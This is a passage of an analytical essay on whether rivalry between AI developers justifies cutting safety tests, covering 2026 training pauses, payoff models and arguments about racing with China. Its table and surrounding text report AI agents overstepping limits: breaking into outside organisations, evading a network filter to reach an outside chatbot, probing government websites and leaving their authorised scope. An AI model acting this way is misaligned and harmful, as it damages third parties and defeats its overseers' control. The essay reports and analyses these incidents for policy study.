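The law now limits how far a company can use such a clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet the European Union's rules, and OpenAI says the document also covers California's law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework goes beyond these legal duties in some areas, and OpenAI could legally relax its requirements only in those areas.

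Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

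This is the clearest case of a developer making its caution depend on how close its rivals are. It resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can be more cautious only when its advantage is larger. The condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's models led Epoch's index when Anthropic changed the policy, and when Anthropic took first place in June, it led by about three weeks of progress. Judging by released models, a pledge that applies only to a developer far ahead of its rivals would have required nothing of Anthropic at either time.

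But both changes concern what a company promises to do, and a clause that permits weaker safeguards isn't evidence that the company has weakened them. Anthropic paused some of its work that summer even though the old pledge no longer applied.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The other details in the table come from reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India, Reuters and ETV Bharat.

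| Decision | Apparent trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned run (announced 18 August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments (disclosed 31 August) | Probably break-ins by its models at three organisations during misconfigured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
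| OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (by 25 September) | An agent evaded a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot | No end date given |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 20 November |
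| Meta delayed a Muse model (Zuckerberg mentioned it on 15 September) | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Not disclosed |

The Associated Press instead links OpenAI's September pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both accounts involve agents going where they shouldn't have.

A pause can reduce testing. Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations as well as training, because the evaluations had become dangerous. Anthropic's models had broken into real companies during hacking tests. A developer may learn less about its models during such a pause, although it can use the time to build a safer place to test them.

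The best example of testing that changed a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly but shelved it after its own tests found a fault, even though Anthropic was ahead on Artificial Analysis's index. The other OpenAI and Anthropic decisions responded to events that had already happened, so they are weaker evidence of how a company treats a warning from a test.

### Did the pauses cost anything?

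None of the companies clearly lost its position after pausing. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index. OpenAI was only 0.8 points behind Anthropic at the start of September, so the August pause was long enough to matter. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch scored it at 167, more than four points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had probably done most of the work on Astra before the pause, so any damage would have shown up in later models.

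OpenAI's later position was a little weaker. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on Artificial Analysis's index, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic had the top two models on the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on 20 November. OpenAI may have lost several weeks near the top by shelving GPT-6.1, but nobody outside the company knows how that model would have scored.

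Anthropic also took first place after its pause, with Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, three weeks after disclosing the pause. Its revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but a training pause doesn't affect sales until the delayed models would have reached customers, so much of the slowdown probably had other causes.

OpenAI's revenue figures are too uncertain to show whether pausing hurt its business. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion on 29 September, while The Business Times had reported over $40 billion in mid-August. A real rise of that size in seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Still, they give no sign that customers left. Even a real increase wouldn't show that the pause had no effect on revenue, because OpenAI also launched Astra in those weeks and might have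 grown faster without the pause.

Meta had less to lose from a short delay, which couldn't cost it first place because its best model was already about six months behind the leader. Zuckerberg also had a reason to publicise the delay, because he was arguing that companies could handle safety without an industry-wide slowdown.

A training pause may also set a developer back less than you would expect from the time lost. Developers have more demand than they can serve, so chips that stop training one model can often serve customers or run other experiments. OpenAI had less scope to reuse its chips this way during its September pause, which also restricted how its best models could be used.

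### Was rivalry the cause?

Experts tend to think that rivalry makes AI more dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers between rounds. Those who rated "competitive dynamics" gave it an average 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. The average fell to 7 percent if they adopted practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

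These are opinions, and they can't show that rivalry reduces testing. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that raises the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, so the experts were judging the severity of an effect that was already part of the definition. They rated only the risks they knew best, and some had nominated themselves, which may have made the panel more worried than experts in general. The survey ended before any of the 2026 decisions.

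Incidents explain the timing of those pauses better than rivalry does. The leading companies had been close for many months, yet OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their models had attacked real organisations. Publicity probably contributed too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the matter quiet. Legal pressure was also growing. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach in September, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. Axios reported that the commission had begun its work before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

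The companies also had a selfish reason to stop. An agent that escapes a test can damage its developer's own systems, expose the developer to lawsuits and frighten its customers. The pauses are what we would expect from the hazard externality, because in each incident a danger to strangers also threatened the company. They give little reassurance about tests for harms that haven't happened yet, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A hurried developer could skip those tests for years without suffering any consequences.

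Rivalry may even have made the pauses easier, because a company loses less ground by stopping when its closest competitor has stopped too. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August, so the two may have overlapped. If the incidents had happened at only one company, it would have faced a harder choice, and we don't know whether it would have paused for as long.

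OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new condition for pausing both refer to rivals, so competition was plainly part of the reason for loosening those rules. The evidence that it shortened tests in 2025 comes from insiders, and automation could plausibly explain part of the change. The public record is also lopsided, because companies announce pauses to look responsible, while news of a skipped test usually has to leak.

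Better data could separate these causes. If each developer published the dates when it started and finished testing every model, outsiders could compare how long testing took with how far ahead the developer was at the time, and check whether tests got shorter when a rival was about to release something. Developers already publish safety documents with many of their models, so adding the dates would take very little work.

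## When would being first justify testing less?

A developer that could win more often by skipping its tests has to weigh what the tests cost against what they prevent. Testing is worth its delay when

p₁[v(q₁) − v(q₀)] > (p₀ − p₁)[v(q₀) − v_L]

The developer's chance of winning is p₀ without testing and p₁ with testing. If it wins, its risk of causing a catastrophe is q₀ without testing and q₁ with testing. Winning at risk q is worth v(q) to the developer. A rival's win is worth v_L to the developer, which includes the risk that the rival causes a catastrophe.

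The left side is how much the tests improve a win, multiplied by the chance that the developer still wins. The right side is how much testing lowers the developer's chance of winning, multiplied by how much worse off the developer is if a rival wins. People who argue for testing less usually say that a rival's victory would be terrible, meaning that v_L is low. But even a terrible loss adds little to the right side if testing barely changes the developer's chance of winning.

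Suppose, with invented figures, that winning safely is worth 100, losing to a rival that avoids catastrophe is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100. Testing cuts the developer's risk from 10 to 5 percent and its chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. The rival's risk is 10 percent. A win is then worth 80 without testing (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100) and 90 with it, and a rival's win is worth −10. The two choices score

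skipping the tests: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−10) = 35

testing: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × (−10) = 30

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Skipping the tests | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 | 30 |
| Losing is worth 80 | 71 | 73.2 |
| Testing costs no chance of winning | 35 | 40 |
| A catastrophe is worth −500 | −5 | −2 |

With the other values in the first row unchanged, testing breaks even if losing is worth about 56, if the tests lower the chance of winning by 5 percentage points instead of 10, or if a catastrophe is 3.5 times as bad as winning is good.

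The last row shows the effect of the hazard externality. A value of −100 may be about right for a company's shareholders, but the public could reasonably put it at −500 or much worse, so tests that aren't worthwhile for the company can still be worthwhile for everyone else.

### The verdict under four structures

The next table applies the example to four kinds of competition. The fourth has two rows because the answer depends on how suppliers allocate their chips. The value of a catastrophe is −100 in every row.

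| Structure | Chance of winning without and with testing | Value of losing | Skipping | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize, close rivals | 50%, 40% | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| Decisive prize, large lead | 90%, 88% | 0 | 71 | 78 |
| Divided commercial prize | 50%, 40% | 80 | 71 | 73.2 |
| Divided models, compute secured in advance | 50%, 40% | 70 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Divided models, compute goes to the leader | 50%, 40% | 30 | 48.5 | 46.2 |

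Trump's slogan describes a race with a decisive prize and close rivals. In such a race, being first can justify testing less, but not if a catastrophe would be bad enough or the tests are quick. The argument also depends on the prize being decisive, which for now means expecting an automated research loop to become self-sustaining. That had not happened by September 2026.

If the prize is decisive and the developer has a large lead, it should test. Its rival's victory would be as bad as in the first row, but a few months of tests hardly make it more likely. This changes only when the tests have used up most of the lead.

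Testing is also the better choice when the commercial prize is divided, because the runner-up keeps most of what it had. This structure is the closest to today's market for business customers. Testing comes out only narrowly ahead in the table because the example assumes that one round of tests lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is a lot.

If several developers share the model market but a few suppliers control the compute, being first may or may not justify testing less. A developer that has secured its chips for years ahead would lose some sales and little else by releasing a model late. But if suppliers move capacity to whichever developer is ahead, or keep it for their own models, a short delay could do lasting damage. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI carries this risk, but signing longer contracts would be a better remedy than skipping tests.

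### Domestic rivals and China

The domestic race is much closer than the race with China. A delay for testing is therefore more likely to let a domestic rival win than to let China win, and losing to a domestic rival matters less.

The argument for testing less often takes the small gap from the domestic race and the terrible loss from the international one. Suppose that testing costs an American developer 10 percentage points of winning chance, as before. Nine of those points go to another American company, whose safe victory is worth 80 to the first, and one goes to a Chinese developer, whose safe victory is worth 0. The expected loss is

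0.09 × (80 − 62) + 0.01 × (80 + 10) = 2.52

The values of the two defeats, 62 and −10, account for each rival's 10 percent risk. The gain from testing is 0.4 × 10, or 4, so the developer should test. If all ten points went to China, the loss would be 9, and the developer should skip the tests.

The nine-to-one split is invented, but some imbalance like it is likely. When one American company stops to test, another American company usually passes it, so the country's lead over China barely changes. The lead shrinks much more if every American company stops at once. A chief executive who distrusts the head of a rival company might value that company's victory at far less than 80, but the government has no obvious reason to agree.

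### The case for a careful leader

The best defence of racing is that somebody will build advanced AI, so it should be somebody careful. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for the technology. If the alternative is a reckless or authoritarian winner, a careful developer may make the world less safe by falling behind.

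Some evidence suggests that rivals are less careful. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation didn't mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but that the omission strengthened the argument for American companies to cut corners too.

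The careful-leader argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose the rival's risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and the careful developer's is 10. Raising the careful developer's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent lowers the total risk from 16 to 15 percent. But if the developer gets those ten points by skipping its tests, it gives up some of the care that made its victory preferable. With the tests, its own risk is 5 percent and the total is

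0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

So testing still lowers the total risk, even though the reckless rival wins more often. Skipping the tests would lower it only if the rival's risk were above 30 percent, three times the developer's own risk without testing.

A developer might skip safety tests anyway to win the prize. If a catastrophe scores −500 and losing scores 0, a 20 percent risk from the rival changes the scores to −30 for skipping and −32 for testing. Skipping now scores higher, although it makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. A company in that position can't claim to be racing for safety, because its reason for skipping the tests is that it wants to win.

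The argument also assumes that winning stops the careless rival from building its own system, which isn't true in a divided market. DeepSeek can release an untested model even if a more careful American company is ahead. A decisive winner might be able to prevent that, but only by gaining the kind of power over others that makes people fear such a winner.

A leader can also make other companies more careful by example, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but points out that a company can do this from second place. If so, it is a reason to stay competitive, but it doesn't justify skipping tests to be first.

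### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept many of the assumptions behind racing but argue that racing is still against a country's own interest. They start with a payoff table in which racing is always the better choice, then change the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone | Both race | Other side races alone |
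|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. By the last row, the race has become a stag hunt.

They put a lower value on winning a race because aligned AI would solve only one of the problems they expect. A small group could misuse an AI that obeys it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each did as they were told. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time to negotiate, and better models can't speed that up much.

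A defender of racing can reply that many of these dangers would exist whoever won, which is partly right. In the inequality, a danger that is the same under either winner lowers both v(q₀) and v_L, so it doesn't change how much worse it is to lose than to win. The danger still matters if testing or a slower pace would reduce it.

Their point about capability restraint, their term for the ability to stop or slow development, is more directly relevant to testing. A test that finds a dangerous model is useful only if the developer can then hold the model back. If competition is so fierce that the developer would release it anyway, q₁ equals q₀, and testing only delays the release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition wasn't yet that fierce by September 2026.

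Defenders of racing also say that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, so slowing down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This is a good answer for research that can use today's models, but a weaker one for problems that appear only in more capable models.

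Their doubt about domination is about how large a lead the winner would need. A short lead would be enough if each new level of AI gave its owner power over everyone one level behind. But if domination required being 15 levels ahead, rivals would have time to copy the leader, steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't cover what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. They consider it unrealistic because they think one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A sceptic could answer that China's intentions might change faster than the United States could regain a lost lead.

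In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) criticize a narrower proposal, a national project to build superintelligence before China does. Such a project makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and both governments know it. But in that case, they argue, China would have good reason to attack the project. If the United States got past that threat, it would be building something stronger than any army during extremely fast progress, when losing control is most likely. And if it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower American democracy as easily as China.

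Katzke and Futerman think China would refrain from attacking a known project only if it expected to have a fair chance of winning the race. That would require a very close race, which leaves no time for safety tests. Anyone who built a large lead to make time for those tests would therefore risk provoking an attack.

China might hesitate to attack, for the same reasons that weaken the threat of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Katzke and Futerman also don't object to the United States keeping a general technological advantage. Their argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a crash programme for superintelligence than to trying to stay a few months ahead.

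They concede that a state might rationally build superintelligence alone. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. But that doesn't settle whether it should test first. If tests would halve the 10 percent risk, they would be worth doing unless the delay gave China more than about a 5 percent chance of building superintelligence first (0.05 ÷ 0.95).

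### Spending a lead on tests

A developer with a six-month lead can stop for two months and still be four months ahead if its rival doesn't speed up. Amodei has argued for using a lead this way since at least his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He worried that if the United States and China were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted to use export controls to keep a two-year lead and spend part of that time on safeguards.

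Amodei has a much shorter lead to work with. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, and twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September.

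Anthropic's own policy on pausing probably didn't require this choice, since the company had no significant lead over OpenAI. The choice is therefore some evidence that a company can slow down with a rival close behind. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei said they would make up for some of the lost time.

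A delay may also mean giving up more capability than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals are speeding up too, a six-week pause now means giving up about as much progress as a twelve-week pause did then.

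Trump starts from the same premise as Amodei, that the United States must stay ahead of China, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Kumari reports his argument that the country must not lose its lead by slowing down. Amodei thinks American companies are far enough ahead to use some of that lead to take reasonable precautions, though he rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. In June he also asked for mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which would go further than Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

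Amodei has the better argument for short delays. A lead of several months protects the country from China, but it does nothing to prevent an accident at home if nobody may use that time for safety. Trump's position would be stronger if the lead were down to a few weeks, or if the proposed tests rarely found anything. Neither man has published an estimate of how much a given test lowers the risk, which they would need to settle the disagreement.

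### Which tests cost little time?

A developer can usually run some of the tests and skip the rest. Suppose the tests in the first example take six weeks, and each week lowers the chance of winning by the same amount. The first week of tests removes four of the five percentage points of risk, and the other five weeks remove the last one. Skipping all the tests scores 35 and running them all scores 30, but running only the first week scores 37.4. Even with a decisive prize and close rivals, the developer should run the quick tests that remove most of the risk and drop the slow ones.

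Testing also delays a release less when it runs alongside development. A developer can run automated checks on unfinished versions of a model during training. Embedded evaluators could start long before release because they would already know the company's systems. So far, thezvi reports, the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access that was promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

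Slower tests by outside experts don't always have to delay a release. A company that sells access to a closed model can start with a small group of customers and continue testing, since it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, so testing has to finish before release. Limited release also doesn't help with dangers that arise inside the company, so tests for loss of control have to come before the developer lets a model work on its successor.

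Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Two weeks is a small part of a lead over China but most of a three-week lead over OpenAI.

### When everyone has to wait

If a rule delays every competitor equally, p₁ equals p₀ and the right side of the inequality is zero. Any test that lowers the risk is then worth doing, unless the benefits of having AI sooner outweigh the reduction in risk. In the first example, testing under such a rule scores 42.5, compared with 35 when nobody tests, partly because the rival's risk also falls to 5 percent.

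Anthropic's proposals reflect this difference. The company waits 14 days when acting alone, but it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test models, and a regulator that can block releases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if breaking a rule costs more than obeying it, careful developers gain a competitive advantage, because they have less to fix before they pass.

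The rule has to require more than a report. Thezvi notes that the major labs already test their models before release, and he worries that a company could satisfy a reporting requirement without changing anything. A rule like that would take little time to follow, but it wouldn't lower the risk much.

An American rule removes the trade-off between testing and being first only among the companies it covers. It still shortens the lead over China with each generation of models. Three generations with a 60-day wait would shorten it by six months if none of the waiting overlapped with other work and Chinese developers kept their pace. Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat, since followers would have less to copy, but a long-lasting American rule would eventually work only if China accepted something similar.

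Kumari reports that Amodei thinks narrow agreements with China, such as one to test models for acute risks, have better prospects than a broad slowdown. He says any agreement needs either strong verification or terms modest enough that a breach wouldn't give one side an overwhelming military advantage. A few weeks of mandatory tests might be modest enough, since a country that secretly skipped them would gain only those weeks.
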